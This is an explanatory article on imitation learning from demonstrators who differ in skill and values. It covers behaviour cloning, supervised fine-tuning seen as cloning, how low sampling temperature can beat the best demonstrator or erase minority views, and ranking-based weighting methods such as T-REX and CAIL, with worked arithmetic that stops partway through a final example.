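# Choosing which demonstrators to imitate when human examples differ in quality and values

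## What goes wrong when a learner imitates everyone alike?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recorded examples instead of from hand-written rules or a numerical score. Engineers use it for robot arms, driverless cars and game-playing programs, and chatbot developers use it to turn a raw language model into one that answers questions. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method is appealing because people can often show what they cannot program. For example, a driver can merge onto a busy motorway without being able to write down the rule for it.

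A demonstrator is a person, a program or another model that supplies examples to the learner. A demonstration is one recorded example. For a robot, it is a sequence of states (camera images, joint positions) and the actions the demonstrator took in them. The learner uses demonstrations to learn a policy, which gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

The textbook problem has one demonstrator who does everything right, and behaviour cloning, the simplest method, assumes this, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Large datasets seldom satisfy the assumption, because collecting them means recruiting many people. Standard algorithms treat all these people as equally expert and learn the weaknesses of the poorer demonstrators, as Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) observe in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise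 of Demonstrators*. Throwing out the poor examples requires someone to watch thousands of recordings and to have an idea of what a good one looks like.

### How a learner imitates

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The state is the input, the demonstrator's action is the label, and training adjusts the policy to predict the label, regardless of whether the action worked. Even with a single perfect demonstrator, cloning has a well-known weakness. A small error takes the policy to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors accumulate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists this drift separately from the errors caused by averaging distinct strategies.

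*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced adversarial imitation, which alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations and training the policy to make that harder. Training continues until the classifier does no better than chance. The aim is to match the demonstrators' occupancy measure, which is how often they reach each state and take each action there. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a perfect match reproduces the recorded behaviour. Drift is less of a problem because the policy acts in its environment during training.

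Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model looks like a different activity. A curator, the person or company that decides what enters the training set, assembles prompts with written answers, and training raises the model's probability of producing those answers. Yet this is behaviour cloning with other names for the parts. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes as

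$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, define SFT this way, as behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss, whether people or a stronger model wrote the answers. To test how faithfully it copies, they used reinforcement learning to build a skilled model on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, then fine-tuned the original model on the skilled model's answers. The student matched its demonstrator. When the answers came from a source that the student's network could not represent, such as a much stronger outside model, the student fell well short. The most capable demonstrator is therefore not always the best one for a given learner. Even when the copying succeeds, the result is only as good as the demonstrator chosen. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical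 lessons on training language models, imitation does not extend to "anything you can only judge".

### Every rule is a choice of weights

One formula covers the options a curator has:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters, and $w_i$ is the weight of demonstration $i$. The term $\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the log-probability the policy assigns to the actions in that demonstration, summed over its steps. Training lowers $L$ by making the recorded actions more probable, especially in demonstrations with large weights.

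When every $w_i$ is 1, the formula is the usual fine-tuning loss, as given in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Filtering uses weights of 0 and 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a version in which examples with a bad score get weight 0 and the rest are weighted in proportion to their score, so ordinary fine-tuning is the case where every example scores 1.

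Fractional weights can also be computed from the model's own probabilities. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes two methods that do this. DFT multiplies each token's loss term by the current model's probability for that token. iw-SFT instead multiplies by the ratio of the current model's probability to a reference model's, and keeps the multiplier between 0.2 and 1.8.

Weighting all the data equally is also a rule for choosing whom to imitate, and it is hardly neutral. A demonstrator who contributes 500 answers counts 500 times as much as one who contributes a single answer of the same length. Anyone the curator never recruited has a weight of 0.

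### Half steer left and half steer right

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. The learner outputs a single steering value $x$, and its loss is the squared distance from each driver's choice:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = x^2 + 1$$

This is smallest at $x = 0$, straight into the obstacle. Every driver was right, and no driver did what the policy does.

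Squared error is a special case of the weighted loss, because $-\log \pi$ reduces to it when the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around one value. Weights therefore apply here too, but they are of limited help. If the drivers who went right have a share $r$ of the total weight, the minimum moves to $x = 2r - 1$. With $r = 0.7$ the car steers 0.4, which no driver did. The car swerves fully to one side only if all the drivers who went the other way get a weight of 0. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and use a policy that can represent two options, which puts probability one half on each side and passes safely every time.

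Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulate by Seeing*, tested learning methods on a real robot arm that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. They recorded 100 demonstrations, half passing the obstacle on one side and half on the other. Squared-error cloning failed in all 20 trials because it pushed the block straight ahead. Their method, which predicts where each candidate action would lead and picks the one that ends closest to the goal, succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. A reinforcement-learning method that also had reward labels succeeded in 90 per cent.

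Adversarial imitation also avoids the crash, but it does so because steering 0 never occurs in the demonstrations and a classifier can easily detect it. In the navigation experiment of *ABC* (2022), half the trajectories led to one corner of a square and half to another. Plain cloning did at least as well as the demonstrators when trained on either half alone, but earned no meaningful reward when trained on both. It predicted the mean of the two options, while an adversarial variant could settle on one.

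It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed cases. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared squared-error policies with generative ones, which output a distribution over actions, on 28 common robot benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The generative policies did better by more than 5 per cent on only a few tasks, those that demand high precision. Replacing a generative policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples made little difference. On a pushing task with two equivalent routes, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.95. *MARS Policy* (2026) still treats multiple valid actions as a difficulty for squared-error policies, but only at particular decision points within a task.

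A test on a real car also suggests that a learner can average two good answers into a bad one. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) reports results from three road sections with side roads the car could have taken by mistake. The swerve rate was 89 per cent for a squared-error model and 33 per cent for a model that could represent several steering angles. Each figure comes from nine passes, and the second model did not need fewer interventions overall. Engineers can mostly prevent this kind of averaging through model design. It rarely arises in this form in language models, which already assign a separate probability to every possible next token.

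### Thirty in a hundred make the same mistake

A richer policy does nothing for the next problem. Take 100 demonstrators in the same state, of whom 70 act correctly and 30 make the same mistake, and let the policy represent any probabilities at all. If $p$ is the policy's probability of making the mistake, the equally weighted loss is

$$-70\log(1-p) - 30\log p,$$

which is lowest where $30/p = 70/(1-p)$, that is, at $p = 0.3$. The cloned policy repeats the mistake 30 per cent of the time. A hundred thousand demonstrators in the same proportions would yield the same 30 per cent, only with less statistical noise.

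Squared error averages the demonstrators' actions, while logarithmic loss averages their action probabilities. More generally, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) state in *VILD* that a learner that treats everyone as an expert learns a policy that averages all demonstrators' decisions, weighted by each demonstrator's share of the data.

Over a long task, a cloned policy can do worse than the people it imitates. Suppose a task contains ten states in which the same 30 of 100 demonstrators make an error. The other 70 per cent finish without one. The cloned policy chooses each action from the current state alone, with a fresh random draw each time, so its probability of finishing without an error is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent.

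Adversarial imitation does not avoid this problem. If a policy never made the demonstrators' mistake, the classifier would learn to distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations, and training would push the policy toward making the mistake.

Weighting the demonstrators differently helps if someone knows which ones are mistaken. When each of the mistaken 30 has weight $w$ and everyone else has weight 1, the policy errs with probability $30w/(30w+70)$. Halving their weight lowers the error rate to about 18 per cent, and a weight of 0 eliminates the error. The DFT rule would also eliminate it, without anyone having to identify the 30. The rule weights each action by its current probability under the policy, which in effect maximises the probability of the recorded actions instead of its logarithm. In this example, the best policy is then to take the most common action every time. If 60 of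 the 100 had been wrong, the same rule would have made the policy repeat their mistake every time.

Code-writing models copy programmers' mistakes because old bugs are in the text they learn to predict. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven language models and found that 44.44 per cent of the bugs they produced were identical to bugs that people had once written. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) took 16,899 single-statement Java bugs and their later fixes, estimated which version had been in the training corpus, and had models continue the code that preceded each bug. The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, especially when the corpus contained only the bug.

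However, the model's output did not match the proportions in its data as closely as in the worked example. The corpus contained only the fix for 14 per cent of the pairs and only the bug for 7 per cent, yet seeing only the fix helped little. A real model can evidently reproduce an error at a higher rate than the error's share of the data. Part of the excess may come from the benchmark, which consists of places where a programmer did go wrong, so the bug may be the natural thing to type there. Models also make errors that they did not copy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce some errors even from flawless data.

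### Slips, consistent mistakes and different aims

The arithmetic is the same whatever lay behind the behaviour of the 30. The right remedy depends on it entirely.

Demonstrators may make mistakes. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write a demonstrator's action as $a = a^* + \epsilon$, where $a^*$ is the action the person meant and $\epsilon$ is a random error, such as a wrong joystick button, a lapse of attention, or a delay in the controls. If these errors scatter evenly around the intended action, averaging cancels them out, and more demonstrations from the same people make the average more accurate. But the same averaging drives a car into an obstacle when some demonstrators steer left around it and others steer right. Sagheb and Losey's method lets the learner replace each recorded action with a nearby one, within a set radius, to reach a simpler and more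 consistent policy. A larger radius suits clumsier demonstrators but takes the policy further from what anyone showed. The method is meant for demonstrators who are all trying to convey the same task.

Cognitive scientists distinguish slips, which are failures of execution, from mistakes, which are failures of planning. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) applies this distinction to videos of people carrying out procedures. Someone who has learned the wrong procedure may execute it perfectly every time, and averaging cannot cancel errors that are all in the same direction. Copying the most common action works only while the mistaken demonstrators are outnumbered, an objection that Sagheb and Losey raise against an earlier method. Demonstrators who are consistently mistaken need less weight. To assign that weight, the curator needs either outside judgement or an assumption about how experts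 behave. Outside judgement is information about what counts as good that does not come from the demonstrations, such as a test score or an expert's answer. Methods that estimate expertise rely on an assumption about experts instead.

A minority of demonstrators may also differ from the rest because they have different aims. For example, some doctors writing model answers for a medical chatbot might recommend whichever treatment adds the most months of life, while others first ask what the patient would give up for those months. Tangkaratt and colleagues usefully separate demonstrators who are equally good but behave differently from those who differ in quality, but equally good demonstrators may still have different goals. Drivers who pass an obstacle on the left or the right share a goal, so the learner can follow either without loss to anyone, but the doctors disagree about the goal itself.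 An average of their answers might satisfy neither group, and giving the smaller group a low weight would treat a disagreement about values as a lack of skill. The remedy is to keep the aims separate, so that the policy can follow whichever one a user asks for, or to choose between them openly and give reasons.

A record of 70 answers one way and 30 the other is consistent with any of these accounts, and also with the 30 being right and the 70 wrong. The loss can be minimized under whatever weights the curator chooses, and each set of weights produces a policy. Neither the record nor the loss therefore shows which weights are right.

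## When can a learner copy everyone and still beat the best of them?

A policy that simply copies its demonstrators repeats their mistakes in proportion, so it cannot outperform the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for the case where every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the action in any given state. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises the loss is the average of the demonstrators' policies. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest one. For example, if three demonstrators act correctly 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the cloned policy is correct 60 per cent of the time.

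Zhang and colleagues then show that the trained policy can sometimes outperform all of its demonstrators when the only change is to how it picks an action from its own probabilities. This requires no new data, no change to its weights and no judgement about which demonstrators are good.

### Turning down the temperature

The usual way to pick is a random draw, after an adjustment that depends on a number called the temperature, $\tau$. In the standard form, which Karan and Du (2025) set out in *Reasoning with Sampling*, the adjustment raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

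$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward actions that were already likely, and near zero the policy almost always takes its most probable action.

Say the demonstrators take the right action 40 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over four wrong ones, at 15 per cent each. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probability of the right action becomes

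$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.15^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.25} = 0.64.$$

If the demonstrators are just as accurate but always choose the same wrong action when they err, that action has probability 0.6, and the same adjustment makes the policy worse.

| How often the policy is right | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.25$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action 0.4, four wrong ones at 0.15 | 40% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
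| Right action 0.4, one wrong one at 0.6 | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues generalise the result in the table. They prove that a learner sampling at any sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does. Their temperature formula differs slightly from the one above, but it has the same limit near zero, and the proof uses only that limit. The proof assumes that all demonstrators face the same mix of states, that the learner can represent any policy, and that training covered every state the learner later encounters.

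Under those assumptions, a single demonstrator can be enough. If someone acts correctly except for occasional random slips, the most common action in each state is the correct one, and a low-temperature policy trained on that person's actions outperforms them. Copying a group of specialists can also work. For example, suppose there are ten demonstrators and ten possible actions, and each demonstrator is always right in a different tenth of the states and guesses at random in the rest. Each is right 19 per cent of the time overall. In any given state, the specialist always chooses the right action and the other nine each choose it a tenth of the time, so it has a probability of 0.19 across the group, while each wrong action has 0.09. A policy near zero temperature therefore chooses the right action in every state.

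In a language model the "action" is one token, so following the majority at each step may not produce the most common answer. Suppose 40 per cent of the example answers to a patient read "Operate now", 30 per cent "Wait a month" and 30 per cent "Wait a year". "Operate now" is the most common answer, but 60 per cent of the answers begin with "Wait", so a model that picks its most probable token at each step will produce one of the "Wait" answers. Karan and Du prove the general point that lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as favouring the most probable whole answers.

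### Chess players under a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess games from Lichess. They trained small transformer networks, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next move, using only games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The networks received the games as plain text, with no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish on weak settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

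At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, although elsewhere the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1,450. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1,500 did not exceed it at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated Stockfish on Lichess to within about 45 to 59 points, and the 1,000-cap model's lead over its demonstrators is many times that. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mixture of Masters* against comparing chess ratings across papers, since hardly any two use the same opponents and rating system, but the comparison here is with the players' own Lichess ratings.

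The gains came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-cap model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, each in their own way, and that the vote discards the blunders. Voting does not produce brilliant moves. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent, and the paper states that it has no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

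Zhang and colleagues propose that the failure at 1,500 occurred because the players had become too alike. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated one who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player is not a 2,000-rated one with slips. They found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the cap rose, but this evidence is suggestive at best. There were only three training sets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is unique. Less variety could also mean either that players share more of their errors or that they agree more often on good moves, and only shared errors would make the vote go wrong.

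### Three routes past the best demonstrator

Removing scattered errors is one of three routes that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call it skill denoising. The other two are skill selection and skill generalisation. To test all three, they created a fictional world of about 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it, and fine-tuned small language models on those paragraphs.

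Skill denoising requires experts who write about the same things and make independent errors. In one experiment, each of 100 experts had only 20 per cent of the facts right, with random errors in the rest. The model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly at temperature zero, compared with close to 20 per cent at temperature 1. The errors were spread over so many wrong names that the correct name could be the most common answer even when only a fifth of the experts gave it.

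The classical guarantees for majority voting assume that voters err independently, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes. Real demonstrators are unlikely to meet that condition, and language models, which now often serve as demonstrators for other models, do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. On a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The vote did not involve a student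 trained on these models, but a student that copied all 15 and answered at near-zero temperature would give much the same answers.

When non-experts share their misconceptions, a learner may still do well if the people who know a subject write more about it. This is skill selection. Take a lawyer who is right 90 per cent of the time on law and 30 per cent on cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite record. On an even mix of questions each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 90 per cent of the material on their own subject, a model that copies both in proportion scores

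$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

on either subject, and does so at temperature 1. The proof that copying cannot beat the best demonstrator no longer applies, because it assumed that everyone was equally likely to supply each answer. In effect, the two experts have set sensible weights themselves, by choosing what to write about. If each wrote mostly about the other's subject, the score would be 36 per cent.

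Abreu and colleagues state the requirement for two demonstrators $a$ and $b$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the demonstrations on $x$ that come from $a$. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to supply more of the answers to it. The condition is necessary for beating both demonstrators, though not sufficient.

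The experiment divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew, and was nearly perfect when there were enough experts. But the simulation appears to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so it is weaker evidence about the shared misconceptions that motivate the idea.

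A designer can also build selection into the learner. Frisoni and colleagues trained separate copies of a chess model on the games of ten grandmasters, joined the five strongest copies, and added a component that learns which two to rely on at each step. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the combination scored 15 points higher on a 100-point scale than the original model, while the best single-grandmaster copy scored 11.5 points higher. Combinations did less well when the same games were split randomly among the copies, so the benefit came partly from keeping each grandmaster's games separate. These results don't show the combination beating the grandmasters, whose ratings average above 2,800, because Stockfish's weakest setting plays at roughly 1,320.

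Skill generalisation is the hardest of the three, because no demonstrator has the answer. For example, the learner might be asked who rules the town where a character died, when one expert's writings name the town and another's name its ruler. The learner needs a common structure for combining the two facts, and enough examples of such combinations. Abreu and colleagues gave a model 80,000 examples in which both facts came from the same expert, then tested it on combinations that crossed experts. The model got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, accuracy passed 60 per cent. Naming the town first turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert knows each half. Unlike real demonstrators, the experts in this test made no factual errors.

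### Sixty doctors against forty

The temperature formula uses only frequencies, so it treats a disagreement about values exactly as it treats a mistake.

Suppose that, of the doctors who disagree about the aim of treatment, 60 per cent favour the longest life and 40 per cent favour asking the patient first. A model that copies all of them in proportion asks first for 40 patients in 100. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and near zero it becomes 100 to 0. The calculation is the same as in the lower row of the table, where a right action at 0.4 lost to a single wrong one at 0.6. Smaller minorities disappear sooner as the temperature falls. A view with 10 per cent support drops to about 1 per cent at temperature 0.5.

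Low temperature removes independent errors because each one is rare, even when errors in total are common. It also removes a minority view, simply because that view is less common than the majority's. The result is amplification, in which a model favours a group's opinions by more than the group's share of the examples. This can happen without any bias in the data or the training. Each patient gets only one answer, so the loss is noticeable only across many patients.

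Setting the temperature back to 1 may not restore minority answers, because training can already have removed them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Over 200 calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. For some of their targets, recovering a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

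They traced the effect through OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the requested proportions and 1 is no overlap, the average gap was 0.24 before fine-tuning, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The stages build on one another, so the figures do not measure what each would do alone. Collapse is also not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that some models give answers that are too varied on some datasets.

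Training that maximises a reward tends to act like a temperature near zero. If the reward reflects what most people prefer and nothing restrains the model, it will give the majority's answer every time, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows with a two-answer example. The paper proposes an extra term in the training objective that keeps the model's answers in proportion to people's preferences, but only for prompts with no single correct answer. Someone has to decide which prompts those are, because a 60/40 split among the doctors isn't enough to identify them.

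## How can people's judgements of quality be turned into weights?

The simplest way to find out which demonstrators are mistaken is to ask someone who can tell, since judging a task is often easier than doing it. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee et al., 2019) uses basketball as an example. Professional games contain about 14 turnovers each, so recordings of them include many errors, and an ordinary fan can spot many of these without being able to play. But nobody can watch every recording, and the methods in this section differ mainly in how much work they require of the judge, from giving every step a numerical score to making a few choices between two recordings. The basic techniques date from 2019 to 2021, and later work mostly tries to use fewer or cruder labels.

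### Scores for a fifth of the data

Wu and colleagues treat a set of demonstrations as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the steps comes from the best policy and the rest from worse ones. A judge gives some of the steps a confidence score $r$, the probability that the step came from the best policy. If $p(x)$ is how often step $x$ (a state and the action taken in it) occurs in the data, Bayes' rule gives its frequency under the best policy:

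$$p_{\text{best}}(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\, p(x)$$

Weighting each example by $r/\alpha$ therefore turns mixed data into expert data. In the earlier case, 70 of 100 demonstrators act correctly and 30 make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of them follow the best policy, and of the other 50, 20 act correctly and 30 make the mistake. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5. The correct action has a confidence $r$ of 50/70, or 0.71, and a weight of 1.43, while the mistake has a weight of 0. The 20 weaker demonstrators who act correctly count as much as the experts because the score is attached to the action rather than the person.

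The first of Wu and colleagues' two methods, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), starts by training a classifier to predict scores for the steps that nobody scored. It then runs adversarial imitation with the weights in place:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\!\left[\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\log(1 - D(x))\right]$$

Here $D(x)$ is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the policy, and the average score is the estimate of $\alpha$.

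The unscored steps also help to train the score predictor, which is odd at first sight, since they contain no information about which steps are good. Let $g$ be the predictor's output for a step and $\ell$ its loss. For a scored step the loss is

$$r\,\ell(g) + (1-r)\,\ell(-g) = r\,[\ell(g) - \ell(-g)] + \ell(-g).$$

The last term does not contain $r$, so unscored steps can help to estimate it and reduce its sampling error. When a judge has scored one step in five, Wu and colleagues give the unscored data 80 per cent of the weight in that estimate.

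Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation step, so the second method, IC-GAIL, does not predict scores. It blends the policy's behaviour with non-expert behaviour in the proportions $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, and trains the policy until a classifier cannot tell the blend from the whole dataset. If the two match, the policy's part must match the experts' part. The scored steps, weighted by $1-r$, represent non-expert behaviour, and the unscored steps represent the whole dataset. When $\alpha$ is small, the policy barely affects the classifier, so Wu and colleagues raised the policy's share to 0.7, which biased the objective.

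Wu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walking robots, with equal amounts of data from one fully trained policy and two half-trained ones. Both methods did much better than unweighted adversarial imitation. However, the scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from people. Adding random noise to the scores did little damage, but this simulates only a judge's random mistakes. They did not test a judge who consistently prefers the wrong behaviour.

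### A cautious judge and a generous one

People also use scales differently. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) note in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* that a careful person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic person would.

Whether two judges' scores produce different weights depends on how the scores differ. Suppose one judge gives two steps 0.9 and 0.3. 2IWIL divides each score by the average, 0.6, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. A harsher judge who halves every score produces the same weights, because the average halves too. A judge who takes 0.2 off every score gives 0.7 and 0.1, and the weights become 1.75 and 0.25. The better step now counts seven times as much as the worse one, instead of three times. If the judges score different demonstrations, those scored by the more generous judge will outweigh equally good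 ones scored by the harsher judge.

A ranking avoids this, since all three judges put the first step above the second, but it does not record how much better the first step is.

### A reward learned from a ranking

The best-known method that uses rankings does not weight the demonstrations at all. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a numerical description of what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. In T-REX, a neural network assigns a reward to every state, and $R_i$ is the total over demonstration $i$. For each pair in which the judge ranked $j$ above $i$, the loss is

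$$-\log \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}.$$

If the network assigns total rewards of 3 to the better demonstration and 2 to the worse, it gives the judge's ordering a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Once the network has learned the ranking, a new policy learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can. Because the policy pursues the inferred aim instead of copying anyone's actions, it can outperform the best demonstration.

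In principle, a few comparisons can rule out most possible rewards. In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) considered rewards that are weighted sums of features. By their formula, each random comparison halves the range of possible rewards, so seven would remove 99 per cent of it. They acknowledge that real demonstrations do not supply random comparisons.

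T-REX's results on Atari video games are impressive but uneven. Brown and colleagues gave it 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained program, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored more than twice as much in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

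T-REX tolerates some wrong judgements. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare recordings of the Atari games. The workers' choices agreed with the true score for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

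### Rankings made by adding noise

The follow-up method, D-REX, doesn't need a person to judge the demonstrations. It first clones the demonstrators, then makes the clone act at random for a growing fraction of the time, and ranks the resulting recordings from least to most random. T-REX then learns a reward function from this ranking and trains a policy to maximize it. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points, while the best demonstration won by 14.

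The ranking is sound only if the clone is clearly better than a random policy. If the demonstrations show a robot arm swinging into an obstacle every time, random movements may be an improvement, and D-REX would learn a reward that favours the collision. Zhang and colleagues blame this for D-REX's poor results on their data, some of which was worse than random. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) add that the amount of noise does not translate directly into a ranking. A little noise while a robot fits a nut onto a peg may do more harm than a lot of noise while its arm crosses empty space.

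Even where the assumption holds, it concerns the demonstrators as a group, so noise can't be used to choose between them. If D-REX cloned the doctors who disagree about the aim of treatment, noise would make the answers worse by either side's standard, and the resulting ranking would not show which side to imitate.

### Learning the weights from a few rankings

Zhang and colleagues' Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL) combines 2IWIL's weights with T-REX's rankings. A judge ranks a small part of the data, 5 per cent in the main experiments. The algorithm then tries to weight all the demonstrations so that a learner trained on them would put the ranked ones in the same order as the judge did.

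This involves two losses. The inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$ is an ordinary imitation loss, computed on the demonstrations with weights $w$. The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how badly the learner orders the ranked demonstrations. Formally, the problem is

$$\min_w L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*(w)), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta, w).$$

An exact solution would mean retraining the learner from scratch for every candidate set of weights. CAIL instead repeats three small steps, with step sizes $\mu$ and $\nu$:

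$$\begin{aligned}
\theta'_{t+1} &= \theta_t - \mu \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_t, w_t)\\
w_{t+1} &= w_t - \nu \nabla_w L_{\text{out}}(\theta'_{t+1})\\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t - \mu \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_t, w_{t+1})
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the pseudo-update, a trial step that shows how each weight would move the learner. The second line changes the weights in the direction that would have improved the ordering of the demonstrations after the trial step. The third line discards the trial step and updates the learner from its starting point with the new weights.

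In Zhang and colleagues' version, every step of every demonstration has its own weight. The inner loss comes from AIRL, an adversarial imitation method that also produces a reward function. The outer loss is the sum, over every pair of ranked demonstrations that the learner puts in the wrong order, of the gap between their total rewards.

### One update by hand

Two drivers approach a crossing. Driver A brakes fully, recorded as 1, and driver B does not brake, recorded as 0. A judge ranks A above B. The learner has a single parameter $\theta$, how hard it brakes, and to keep the arithmetic short its inner loss is squared error:

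$$L_{\text{in}} = \tfrac{1}{2} w_A(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} w_B\,\theta^2$$

The learner scores each demonstration as minus half its squared distance from $\theta$. It therefore scores B above A whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, and the outer loss is the size of that error, $L_{\text{out}} = \max(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - \theta)$. The example starts with $\theta = 0.2$, both weights at 1, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$.

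The gradient of the inner loss is $(0.2 - 1) + 0.2 = -0.6$, so the trial step goes to $\theta' = 0.26$. Each extra unit of $w_A$ would have moved that step up by 0.08, and each extra unit of $w_B$ would have moved it down by 0.02. Since the outer loss falls as $\theta'$ rises, the weights change to

$$w_A = 1 + 5 \times 0.08 = 1.4, \qquad w_B = 1 - 5 \times 0.02 = 0.9.$$

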